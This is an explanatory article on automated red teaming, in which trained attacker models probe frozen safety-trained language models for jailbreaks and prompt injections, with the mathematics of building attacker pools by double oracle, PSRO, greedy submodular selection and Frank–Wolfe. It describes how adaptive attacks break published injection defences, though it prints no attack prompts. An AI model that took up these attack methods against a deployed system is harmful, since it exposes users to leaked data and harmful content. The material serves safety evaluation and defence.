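# Automated adversarial testing of frozen safety-trained models with iteratively trained attackers

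## The frozen target, the trained attacker and the judge

Automated adversarial testing looks for faults in a language model by training a second language model to provoke them. It is a form of red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to learn where it fails. The model under test is called the *frozen target* because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed during the test. It has already gone through safety training. The second model, the *attacker*, writes inputs meant to make the target fail. A *judge*, which may be a classifier, another language model or a person, decides whether each answer counts as a failure. In the iterated form, developers train one attacker after another against the same target and keep them all in an *attacker pool*.

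Large companies now use trained attackers when building models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker of the same name, which OpenAI trained with roughly as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. OpenAI then used the attacks to harden GPT-5.6.

### What safety training does, and what counts as a failure

After its first training, a language model continues text, and it will continue a harmful request much as it would a harmless one. Safety training changes this behavior. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts with the answers they want and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse too much, describes the usual method, which is to mix harmful prompts paired with refusals into ordinary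 instruction data. In earlier work that the paper cites, refusals making up about 5% of the data were often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of harmful prompts.

Many developers then add reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that, for GPT-5, OpenAI gave each answer a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and multiplied them. A severe violation gets a safety score of zero, so its total is zero however helpful it is, while a curt refusal is safe but gets a low total because it helps little. OpenAI's earlier models had learned to comply or refuse according to the apparent intent of the request, which was a cruder and more brittle rule. When Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's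 o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge in two different wordings, it answered the neutral wording in full and refused the blunter one.

How much such training protects a model has to be measured. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, found that models trained on human feedback became harder for human testers to break as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while the other kinds of model tested showed no such trend. The protection can also be shallow. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three open models and found that the choice of method changes how a model computes a refusal. None of the methods simultaneously spread refusal beyond a few fragile components, preserved general ability and left refusals correctable with small edits.

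Failures fall into two broad classes, *jailbreaks* and *prompt injections*. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to supply something harmful that its developer's policy forbids. In a prompt injection, the model obeys instructions that it should rank below someone else's. Wallace and colleagues separate direct injections, which a user types to override the developer's instructions, from indirect ones, which sit in outside material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. Jailbreaks mostly concern content that is harmful to the public, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second*, whereas injections tend to harm particular users, for example by leaking their data or deleting their files.

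A program can often check whether an injection succeeded, for example by checking whether the agent sent the email, but judging a jailbreak requires deciding how much help is too much. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, OpenAI's policy depends on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, so a general overview may be acceptable where detailed instructions would not be. Any automatic judge only approximates such a standard, and its errors affect every result based on its verdicts.

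### One round of testing

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. Testers at the chip company NVIDIA start from a goal in plain words, such as getting the target to produce malware. A large model turns the goal into specific examples and a scoring rubric. The attacker, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, reads an instruction built from these and writes an input for the target. The judge, another language model, compares the target's answer with the rubric. The attacker then receives a low reward if its output was too garbled to contain an attack, a slightly higher one for a well-formed attack that failed, and a high one for an attack that worked. A training algorithm uses these rewards to update only the attacker's weights, making the better-scoring outputs more probable, and the attacker writes again.

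In OpenAI's more elaborate loop, GPT-Red can try drafts on the target, read the responses and revise before it submits a final attack. Only the final attack can earn a reward. Automatic checks give zero reward to any attack that breaks the rules, for example by altering something a real intruder could not reach.

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the attacker is a *policy*, written π. Given an instruction *z*, it assigns a probability to every input *x* that it might write. The target *p* replies with an answer *y*, which usually varies from one try to the next. The *reward* R(*y*) is the judge's score for that answer. Training raises the expected reward,

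$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D},\;x\sim\pi(\cdot|z),\;y\sim p(\cdot|x)}\,[R(y)],$$

which is the average score over three random draws: an instruction from the training set 𝒟, an input from the attacker and an answer from the target. Because the target is frozen, *p* is the same at the end of training as at the beginning.

An attacker that pursued this quantity alone could drift into gibberish that the judge happens to misread, or settle on a single phrase. Trainers therefore usually charge it for straying from its starting point. The objective as Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) give it in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* is

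$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|z)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot|z)\big)\big].$$

Here π_ref is a reference model, typically the one the attacker started from. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is the average, over the attacker's own outputs, of log(π(*x*|*z*)/π_ref(*x*|*z*)). It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the attacker favours text that the reference model would rarely write. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. A high β keeps the attacks fluent and varied, but also weak if the starting model was a poor attacker. Lowering β makes more attacks succeed but also makes them more repetitive. Hong and colleagues point out that neither term rewards the attacker for finding anything new, which is one cause of *narrowing*, the loss of variety as training goes on.

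When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, expected reward equals the chance that a single attempt succeeds on the training tasks, as Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Climbing the Hill*. Training thus raises the success rate that testers later report. Training can also stall completely, because the algorithm that Yin and colleagues used learns from the differences between a group of *K* attempts at one task, and it learns nothing when they all succeed or all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*. With eight attempts and a success probability of one in a thousand, the attacker learns from fewer than one group in a hundred.

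The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that the judge counts as failures of the target. Published figures under that name often measure something else, most commonly the share of tasks on which at least one of several attempts worked. Yin and colleagues' best attacker against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts, but on 45.0% of tasks when it had ten tries at each. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 answers per prompt to choose from, and its rival scored 31% with only one. At 392 tries, a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. They conclude that two rates are comparable only if both estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it validly in both cases.

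### Why testers freeze the target

If the target learns during the test, the results are hard to interpret. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against defenders that were also learning, and the attacker's success rate dipped whenever a defender started blocking one of its strategies. Nobody could tell from the dip alone whether the attacker had got worse or the defender had got better. When the target's weights are fixed, a change in the success rate over training comes from the attacker or from chance.

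Freezing the target also keeps the test focused on the model a developer is about to release, since retraining it partway through would produce a different model. Comparisons between attackers need a frozen target too. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) ran several attackers against the same targets with the same amount of compute, and the comparison would have meant little if each attacker had faced its own altered copy. Similarly, pooled attacks from the first and tenth rounds can count as findings about one model only if that model has not changed.

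Fixing the weights does not make a test fully repeatable, because the model's answers also depend on the operator's standing instructions and on settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts from two Llama 2 models under 49 different settings. The success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Testers have to fix and publish these settings along with the weights, and even then results will vary by chance between runs.

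Testing a frozen model cannot show how the model would respond to repair. The results also become outdated. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends re-examining safeguards periodically, because new attacks can emerge quickly and models change. The paper also lists threats that written inputs cannot test, such as an outsider stealing the weights or retraining the model on harmful data.

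A larger omission is the system around the model. Products have filters and monitoring, and operators can ban abusive accounts. Wallace and colleagues concede that one of their main evaluations overstates what real attackers would achieve, because it ran without such safeguards. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, want research to move toward whole systems for this reason. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) likewise describes red teaming as emulating real attacks on end-to-end systems. Testing the bare model can also understate the risk, since a deployed system may expose tools and data that the test never touched.

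### Three kinds of attacker

A fixed list of prompts is the easiest attacker to run. Every model gets the same questions, which makes scores easy to compare, but the prompts don't adapt to the target's responses. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection that had allowed success rates as low as 1% on a benchmark's fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Across twelve published defences, their adaptive attacks mostly had success rates above 90%, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones against every type of defence it tested on a Llama model.

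A search attacker uses an ordinary language model that proposes an input, reads the outcome and revises, sometimes keeping a tree of variants or combining the better ones. The model's weights never change, so it learns nothing lasting and must start a new search for each task. A trained attacker requires work up front, when reinforcement learning changes its weights. After that, as *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) notes, testers can generate as many new attacks as they like with little extra effort. The attacker can be trained and used with only black-box access to the target, meaning that it sees the target's answers but not its internals.

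Search and training overlap in practice, since OpenAI trained GPT-Red to search well. Trained attackers also don't win on every measure. Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI, an attacker that needs no training. It works through a published catalogue of 34 injection techniques and reworks failed attempts. On a standard benchmark, against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, it got more than 90% of the techniques to work at least once. No rival passed 65%, and two of the three adaptive rivals were trained attackers. This measure favours AutoPI, because it searches with the same catalogue used to measure its breadth. One of the trained rivals had the highest success rate at equal cost.

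### From one attacker to a pool

The trained attacker dates back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Until then, testing had relied mostly on people writing prompts by hand. The DeepMind group had a language model write half a million questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. Before the attacker was trained, 3.7% of its questions (18,444) drew an offensive reply. After reinforcement learning, more than 40% did, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible" because the attacker had converged on one successful theme. The target was easy by present standards, since it relied on a written prompt rather than safety training to keep its replies polite.

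Perez and colleagues also sorted the failures from the untrained attacker into 100 clusters by wording. The failures in some clusters shared a fault, such as going along with dubious premises or responding to personal questions with vulgarity. A *failure mode* is a group of failures that have the same cause or are triggered in the same way. A developer who wants to repair a model needs to know its failure modes far more than its success rate.

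Testers use pools of attackers to try to find more of the target's failure modes. The idea comes from game theory, where the double oracle method and its reinforcement-learning version, PSRO, build a list of strategies by repeatedly adding the best reply to what the other side is doing. In testing, each new attacker is a *learned best response*, meaning that it has been trained to do well against the target but hasn't been proven to be the best possible attacker. Testers hope this will increase the pool's *coverage*, which is the share of the target's failure modes that its members can trigger, weighted by importance where testers have assigned weights.

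Success rates are a poor guide to how many kinds of failure a pool finds. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test called ASPIRE in which a search that only refined known attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that only explored succeeded less often, 40.0% of the time, but found 81.

A tester must also decide what to conclude when the pool stops finding anything new. According to Perez and colleagues, if no test case elicits harm, that is evidence of low risk on the kind of cases tested. How far the evidence extends beyond those cases depends on the attackers. In another result that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but it withstood an attacker restricted to a single technique in only 36%, so the general attacker had evidently not exhausted that technique. Yin and colleagues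 found that attackers trained directly against GPT-5.6-Luna never succeeded, while an attacker of the same size that had first trained on an easier model went on to break it on 93.8% of tasks within ten tries.

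## What theory guarantees when best responses are added to a pool

There is a game-theoretic proof that growing a pool one best response at a time succeeds, but it assumes that both players can change their strategies. A frozen target can't, so results on choosing a few items that together cover as much as possible fit better, though their guarantees are weaker.

### Double oracle

In a two-player *zero-sum game*, whatever one side gains the other loses. Adversarial testing would be such a game if the developer could choose among many versions of the target, with the attacker gaining whatever failure rate the developer suffered. Either side may choose among its options at random, using a set of probabilities called a *mixed strategy*. Let V(*d*, *a*) be the expected failure rate when the developer plays the mixed strategy *d* and the attacker plays *a*. The pair is an *equilibrium* if neither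 side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium, and all its equilibria give the same expected failure rate, called the value of the game.

Linear programming finds an equilibrium easily when the table of payoffs is small. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), faced a table that could get very large. They wanted a robot to cross a building unseen while an opponent chose where to hide sensors. Their *double oracle* method never writes out the whole table. It needs an oracle for each side, meaning a procedure that returns a best response to any mixed strategy of the opponent. In the testing game it would run as follows:

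1. Start each side's list with one arbitrary strategy.
2. Solve the *restricted game*, in which both sides may use only the strategies on their lists. The solution is an equilibrium pair, *d* and *a*.
3. Search all possible strategies, listed or not, for the target version that fails least against *a* and the attack that succeeds most against *d*.
4. Add both to the lists and return to step 2, or stop if both were on the lists already.

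Each round also gives a lower and an upper bound on the value of the game. An attacker who plays *a* is guaranteed at least the failure rate of the best version against *a*, which is the lower bound. A developer who plays *d* never suffers more than the success rate of the best attack against *d*, which is the upper bound. In practice, McMahan and colleagues stop when the bounds differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

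The method always ends at an equilibrium. The lists only grow and the game is finite, so eventually there is a round in which neither side has anything to add. In that round, the best version against *a* is already on the developer's list. Since *d* is the best version on that list against *a*, the floor equals V(*d*, *a*). By the same reasoning, the ceiling also equals V(*d*, *a*). So no version, listed or unlisted, does better than *d* against *a*, and no attack does better than *a* against *d*, which makes the pair an equilibrium of the full game.

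Rock-paper-scissors is a worst case for the method, which must add every strategy before it finds the true solution of playing each a third of the time. If both players start with only rock, each adds paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper. While the lists contain only rock and paper, the restricted solution is to always play paper, which loses every time to scissors and so is no better than always playing rock. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-Play PSRO* that a strategy's *exploitability*, the amount an opponent could gain by responding to it perfectly, can even rise before the method finishes. They also give a larger version of the game in which the method must again add every strategy.

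On real problems the method often stops much earlier. With 328 possible sensor placements on a small map, McMahan and colleagues needed 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took 104.2 seconds. Such savings are not guaranteed in general. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), cites a proof that the number of rounds grows exponentially in some games with many moves.

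### PSRO

Nobody has an exact oracle for a complex video game, let alone for a language model. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore replaces the exact parts of double oracle with approximate ones and calls the result policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. The strategies are policies, usually neural networks, and reinforcement learning replaces the exact oracle. The method estimates each entry in the payoff table by playing two policies against each other many times and averaging the scores.

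Each round of PSRO begins with a *meta-strategy solver*, a procedure that turns this table into probabilities over each side's policies. PSRO then trains a new policy, drawing an opponent for each practice game according to those probabilities and keeping that opponent fixed during training. At the end of the round, it adds the new policy to the pool, plays the missing pairings and computes new probabilities.

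If the solver returns an equilibrium of the restricted game, PSRO is double oracle with learned responses. If the solver weights all earlier opponents equally, PSRO becomes fictitious play, and if it puts all the weight on the latest opponent, PSRO becomes a chain in which each policy is trained against the one before. Lanctot and colleagues preferred to give every policy in the pool some minimum probability, because a new policy trained only against the equilibrium mixture may do badly against strategies that the mixture leaves out.

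PSRO keeps a version of the convergence proof. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, it reaches an equilibrium of a finite game, given enough rounds, as long as training always has some chance of finding an improvement where one exists. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) state this condition as a requirement that each side keep receiving new policies. Neither condition limits how long convergence takes.

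Relying on learned responses weakens the stopping rule more, because double oracle stops when no better response exists, whereas PSRO has to stop when training fails to find one. A player's *regret* is how much more its best response would have earned, so a learned response that falls short of the best gives too low an estimate. Bighashdel and colleagues quote a suitably cautious interpretation of such a result: "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (Nash equilibrium). A training run that got stuck would give the same result, even if a better response existed.

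The same design works with other kinds of oracle. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write programs for both sides, with one pool of programs that solve problems and another of programs that generate hard ones.

### What happens when the target is frozen

When testers freeze the target, the developer's list has one entry and never gets another. Call that version *d*₀. The attacker's oracle must now find

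$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}V(d_{0},\pi),$$

the attacker with the highest success rate against *d*₀. The pool appears nowhere in this expression. The oracle therefore faces the same problem in every round and returns the same attacker. Once π* is in the pool, the floor and the ceiling both equal its success rate, and double oracle stops. Combining attackers can't raise the rate either, because a mixture succeeds as often as its members do on average, and an average can't exceed the best of them.

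Freezing the model also makes a single round of training manageable. As Lanctot and colleagues observe, once the other players are fixed, finding a best response becomes an ordinary learning problem for one player. But in a zero-sum game, players mix strategies because the opponent can respond. McMahan and colleagues' robot needs to vary its route only because it doesn't know where the sensors are. If it knew, it could plan one best route and take it every time.

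An attacker that maximises success against a frozen target can settle on one input for each instruction. Perez and colleagues' attacker converged on a single theme, which was consistent with its training objective. The usual penalty for straying from a reference model keeps some variety within an attacker, but it doesn't make the next attacker different. With the penalty, the objective has a single optimum, which gives each input a probability proportional to π_ref(*x*|*z*)·exp(r(*x*)/β), where r(*x*) is the average reward for that input. Training again with the same reward and penalty therefore has the same optimal attacker.

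In practice, two training runs rarely produce the same attacker, and several attackers may tie for the highest success rate. Either can add new failures to the pool, but only by luck. To vary the pool deliberately, testers have to change what each new attacker is trained to do.

One way is to multiply the reward for each failure by the chance that the existing attackers would have missed failures of that mode. A copy of an existing attacker then gets little reward. The trainer needs some way to tell which mode a failure belongs to, or at least whether two failures are alike.

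Testers can also train attackers against a copy of the frozen target, which they patch after each round to block the failures already found. Each patch changes the copy, so the best response changes too. The testers must then run the attacks on the original, because retraining the copy may have given it faults that the original doesn't have. If a patch blocks only the exact wording of old attacks, the next attacker can succeed by rephrasing them. A patch that blocks too much keeps attackers from finding failure modes that are still open in the original.

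The simplest change is to assign each attacker a different goal, such as a kind of harm or a class of technique. The attackers can then train in parallel without a record of what the others have found. However, someone has to choose the goals beforehand, and a failure mode that none of them covers may never be targeted.

### Measuring coverage

A formula for the coverage of a pool makes it possible to say how well these changes can work. Suppose that the target has failure modes numbered *m* = 1, 2, and so on, with weights *w*_m that sum to 1. Let *p*_km be the probability that attacker *k* triggers mode *m* at least once within an agreed number of attempts. The expected coverage of a pool *S* is

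$$F(S)=\sum_{m}w_{m}\Big(1-\prod_{k\in S}(1-p_{km})\Big).$$

The product is the probability that every attacker in the pool misses mode *m*, so 1 minus the product is the probability that at least one succeeds. *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions* (Streeter and Golovin, 2008) uses the same formula for a general problem in which each activity has some chance of completing each of several subtasks.

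Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the attackers succeed or fail independently. Freezing the target helps, since one attacker's attempts don't change the target's weights for the next. Each attacker must also draw its own instructions, because two attackers given the same unusually easy instruction would tend to succeed together. The formula wouldn't hold for a live product that blocked an account after a few suspicious messages.

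Adding an attacker *j* raises coverage by

$$F(S\cup\{j\})-F(S)=\sum_{m}w_{m}\,p_{jm}\prod_{k\in S}(1-p_{km}).$$

This gain is never negative, and it can only shrink as the pool grows, because every new member makes the products smaller. An attacker that triggers a single mode with probability 0.6 adds 0.6 of that mode's weight to an empty pool. A second copy adds 0.24, and a third adds 0.096. Functions with such diminishing returns are called *submodular*, and mathematicians have studied how to maximise them since the 1970s.

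### The greedy bound

At each step, the *greedy* method adds the attacker that raises coverage most. It never reconsiders an earlier choice, so it can miss the best pool, but its coverage can't be too far below that pool's.

To see why, let OPT be the coverage of the best pool of *k* attackers, and let *S*_i be the greedy pool after *i* additions. If a tester added all *k* members of the best pool to *S*_i at once, coverage would be at least OPT. Because of diminishing returns, the *k* members together add no more than the sum of what each would add alone. At least one of them must therefore add (OPT − F(*S*_i))/*k* or more, and the greedy choice adds at least as much as that one. Each step thus closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap:

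$$\mathrm{OPT}-F(S_{i+1})\le\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)\big(\mathrm{OPT}-F(S_i)\big).$$

After *k* steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of OPT. That fraction is always below 1/e, where e ≈ 2.718, which gives

$$F(S_k)\ge\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)\mathrm{OPT}\approx0.63\,\mathrm{OPT}.$$

The guarantee is slightly better for small pools. A greedy pool of four attackers covers at least 68% of what the best pool of four covers. In general, no efficient method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) unless P = NP, but testers can raise the guarantee by training more attackers. The survey *Submodular Function Maximization* shows that a greedy pool of ℓ attackers covers at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/*k*) of what the best pool of *k* covers, so five times as many attackers are enough for about 99%.

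The guarantee is relative to OPT, the value of the best pool that the available attackers could form. A failure mode that none of these attackers can trigger adds nothing to OPT, so a pool can reach 100% of OPT and still miss most of the target's failure modes.

The proof also assumes that each step finds the very best addition, which no training run can promise. Goundan and Schulz (2007), in *Revisiting the Greedy Approach to Submodular Set Function Maximization*, worked out what happens when each step gains only a fraction *b* of the greatest possible gain. Each step then closes *b*/*k* of the gap instead of 1/*k*, and the result is

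$$F(S_k)\ge\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac bk\Big)^k\Big]\mathrm{OPT}\ge(1-e^{-b})\,\mathrm{OPT}.$$

Attackers that are half as good as they could be still guarantee 39% of the best coverage, and attackers a tenth as good guarantee about 9.5%. By the same argument, a tester can compensate for weaker attackers by adding more of them. At *b* = 0.5, doubling the number of attackers restores the original 63% guarantee.

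Training might instead miss the best gain by a fixed amount, ε. Each step then adds at most ε to the gap, so *k* steps cost at most *k*ε:

$$F(S_k)\ge\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)\mathrm{OPT}-k\varepsilon.$$

Streeter and Golovin prove a general form of this bound, in which the misses can vary from step to step and the total loss is at most their sum. An absolute miss matters most late in testing, when the remaining gains are small. If the best remaining attacker would add 0.03 and training misses by up to 0.03, the new attacker may add nothing.

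Goundan and Schulz also note that with exact greedy steps, the gains can only fall from one round to the next, which helps a tester judge when to stop. If the best available attacker would now add *g*, then *n* more attackers of any kind will add at most *ng*. With imperfect steps, the gains can rise again after a poor round, and the limit becomes *ng*/*b*, which a tester can't calculate without knowing *b*.

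A guarantee also holds when goals are assigned in advance. Suppose each goal is allotted a fixed number of attackers, and each new attacker is the one that adds the most coverage to the whole pool among those allowed for its goal. Goundan and Schulz show that such a pool reaches at least half the coverage of the best pool with the same quotas, whatever the order of the goals. With steps of quality *b*, the guaranteed fraction is *b*/(1 + *b*), or one third at *b* = 0.5. The guarantee requires each attacker to account for what the others cover. Training the attackers in isolation loses nothing if the goals lead to entirely separate failure modes, but the attackers may duplicate each other's work where the modes overlap.

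All these bounds assume that coverage is known, but testers have to estimate it from a judge's verdicts on a limited number of attempts. *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (2024) studies measures that differ from a truly submodular one by a small relative error. Greedy selection of a pool of *k* keeps a constant-factor guarantee if the error is at most about 1/*k*, or 5% for 20 attackers, but can lose it if the error is slightly larger. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Influence Maximization* (2019) gives a much more cautious condition that is enough to keep every step within 10% of the best. For the same pool, it would require an error of about 0.03%, which few judges could achieve.

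### An example with four failure modes

Suppose a target has four equally important failure modes, A, B, C and D. Each mode has one specialist attacker that triggers only that mode, with probability 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.02 for D.

A tester who trains four plain best responses gets the A specialist every time. The pool misses mode A only if all four copies fail, which has probability 0.1⁴. Coverage is therefore (1 − 0.0001)/4, or just under 0.25. A single copy would give 0.225, so the other three together add only about 0.025.

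The greedy method gives a better pool. The table shows how much each specialist would add to coverage in each round.

| Round | A | B | C | D | Chosen | Coverage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2250 | 0.1500 | 0.0750 | 0.0050 | A | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.0225 | 0.1500 | 0.0750 | 0.0050 | B | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.0225 | 0.0600 | 0.0750 | 0.0050 | C | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0600 | 0.0525 | 0.0050 | B | 0.510 |

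Four greedy additions double the coverage to 0.51, but the last one is a second attacker for mode B instead of a first one for mode D. No other pool of four specialists reaches 0.51, and the best possible pool also has no attacker for mode D, so this choice isn't a flaw of the greedy method.

If the tester continues, the first 14 attackers consist of two for mode A, four for B and eight for C, with a coverage of 0.73. The fifteenth is the first to target D, and it has a 2% chance of triggering that mode. The D specialist would be chosen in the fourth round only if D had more than twelve times the weight of each other mode. That weight might be reasonable if D represented a catastrophic failure, but the tester would have to know about D to assign it.

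A training method that can't produce a D specialist would build the same pool for the first 14 rounds, with the same coverage and gains. The tester couldn't tell from those rounds that the method would miss one of the four modes.

With one attacker for each mode, coverage would be 0.455. The tester would lose 0.055 of expected coverage in return for a small chance of learning that mode D exists, which is a worse choice when judged by coverage alone.

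### The Frank–Wolfe method

Maximising coverage requires the tester to sort failures into modes. The *Frank–Wolfe method*, published in 1956, can choose the next attacker without this sorting if the tester can define another smooth measure of how good a mixture of attackers is. The method builds a mixture *x*, which gives each attacker a share of the attempts, rather than a set. The measure *f*(*x*) must be concave, meaning that the average of two mixtures scores at least as high as the average of their scores. A measure that combines success with variety can be concave.

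In round *t* the method calculates the slope of *f* at the current mixture, which is how fast the score would rise if each attacker received a slightly larger share. It then finds the attacker *s*_t with the steepest slope and mixes it in:

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\gamma_t)\,x_t+\gamma_t\,s_t,\qquad\gamma_t=\frac{2}{t+2}.$$

Finding *s*_t is again a best-response problem, but the reward is given by the slopes, which depend on the mixture so far. An attacker that already has a large share of the mixture gets less reward, so the next round can produce a different best response even though the target hasn't changed.

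Jaggi (2013), in *Revisiting Frank-Wolfe*, proves for the equivalent problem of minimising a convex function that after *t* rounds

$$f(x^{*})-f(x_t)\le\frac{2C}{t+2},$$

where *x** is the best mixture. The constant *C* measures how sharply *f* curves away from its tangents. Each round reduces the remaining error by the fraction γ_t, and the curvature adds back at most γ_t²*C*/2. With γ_t = 2/(*t* + 2), induction on these two effects gives the bound. Halving the error takes about twice as many rounds. *Frank-Wolfe Beyond 1/t Convergence* (2026) includes computer-checked proofs of a guarantee of this kind for three different rules for choosing γ_t.

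If *f* is just the average success rate, it is linear in the shares, so its slopes are constant and *C* is zero. The method then finishes in one round with a single attacker. Double oracle gave the same result against a frozen target.

The four specialists show what a penalty for concentration changes. Let *x*_i be the share of attempts that goes to specialist *i*, let *p*_i be its success probability, and let

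$$f(x)=\sum_i p_i x_i-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i x_i^{2}.$$

The slope for each specialist is *p*_i − λ*x*_i, so a specialist becomes less attractive as its share grows. With λ = 1 and equal shares at the start, the method picks A, then B, then A, then C. After these four picks, the shares are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.4 for C and zero for D. The score is 0.42, and the best possible score is 0.52. With *C* = 2, the bound allows an error of up to 0.67, so it is very loose here.

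At λ = 1, the best mixture still gives the mode D specialist no share. The specialist gets a share once λ exceeds 1.74, and this reaches about 10% at λ = 3. A penalty on repeating attackers can therefore direct effort to a mode that has produced almost no failures, while a reward for coverage alone doesn't do this until the easier modes are nearly exhausted. However, the guarantee applies to *f*, and a mixture with a high *f* may cover less than the greedy pool.

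Jaggi shows that with imperfect attackers, the Frank–Wolfe bound grows only by a factor of 1 + δ if each round comes within δ*C*/(*t* + 2) of the steepest slope. This margin shrinks as *t* grows, so later attackers must come closer to the best than earlier ones. For some measures, no method of choosing *t* members can produce a mixture with an error much smaller than 1/*t*.

A tester can also decide when to stop by using the difference between the steepest slope and the average slope of the current mixture, which is never smaller than the remaining error. After four rounds of the example, this difference is 0.26, while the true error is 0.10. A tester can calculate it without knowing the best score, but only by finding the attacker with the steepest slope. If training returns a worse attacker, the calculated difference is too small, and the mixture looks closer to the best than it is.

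The bound needs a finite *C*, which is guaranteed if the slopes don't change too abruptly. If they change by at most *L* times the distance between two mixtures, *C* is at most *L* times the square of the greatest distance between any two mixtures. *Convergence Analysis of the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm and Its Generalization in Banach Spaces* (2017) shows with a simple example that this reasoning can fail for functions whose slopes change faster. Entropy, a common measure of variety, has this problem. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Frank–Wolfe with an entropy term to train each attacker away from the ones before it. The slopes of the entropy term contain the logarithm of the probability that the pool gives to an input, which falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. *C* is then infinite, and the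 standard bound puts no limit on the error.

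## Why the guarantees weaken when attackers are learned

A successful attack proves that a failure exists, provided the judge was right, but a failed attack proves much less. The target's safety depends on the success rate of the best possible attacker, and a trained attacker's success rate is only a lower bound on it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about every test that feeds inputs to a model, because nobody can try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), there are 10^100 possible inputs of 20 tokens.

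Of the floor and the ceiling that double oracle puts on the failure rate, a learned best response supplies only the floor. In the terms that McAleer and colleagues use, an attacker π̂ is an *ε-best response* if it scores within ε of the best attacker π*:

$$V(d_0,\hat\pi)\ge V(d_0,\pi^{*})-\varepsilon.$$

Every attacker satisfies this for some ε. Testers can estimate the left-hand side by running the attacker, but they can't determine ε from the test.

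Stopping when a new attacker does no better than the pool therefore shows only that this training method yields no further improvement within this budget.

Yin and colleagues got a false certificate of this kind when they trained attackers directly against GPT-5.6-Luna, since an attacker trained in stages later broke the same target. Two published training methods designed for targets that rarely fail scored zero against both Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. A tester who followed the rule would have stopped after one round, having found no failures.

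### Rewards too rare to learn from

Reinforcement learning can make an attack more common only after the attacker has produced it at least once. Suppose an untrained attacker triggers a certain failure mode once in a million attempts, and the tester can afford 100,000 attempts. The chance of seeing the failure at all is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-0.1}\approx 9.5\%.$$

In the other 90.5% of runs, the attacker never triggers the failure, so training has nothing to reinforce. The attacker would need about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once.

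The calculation assumes that the attacker keeps triggering the mode at its original rate. If the attacker succeeds with an easier mode first, training shifts attempts towards that mode and may push the rare mode's rate below one in a million. A single success with the rare mode may also not be enough for the attacker to learn it. In groups of eight, 100,000 attempts make 12,500 groups, and one success affects the comparison in only one of them.

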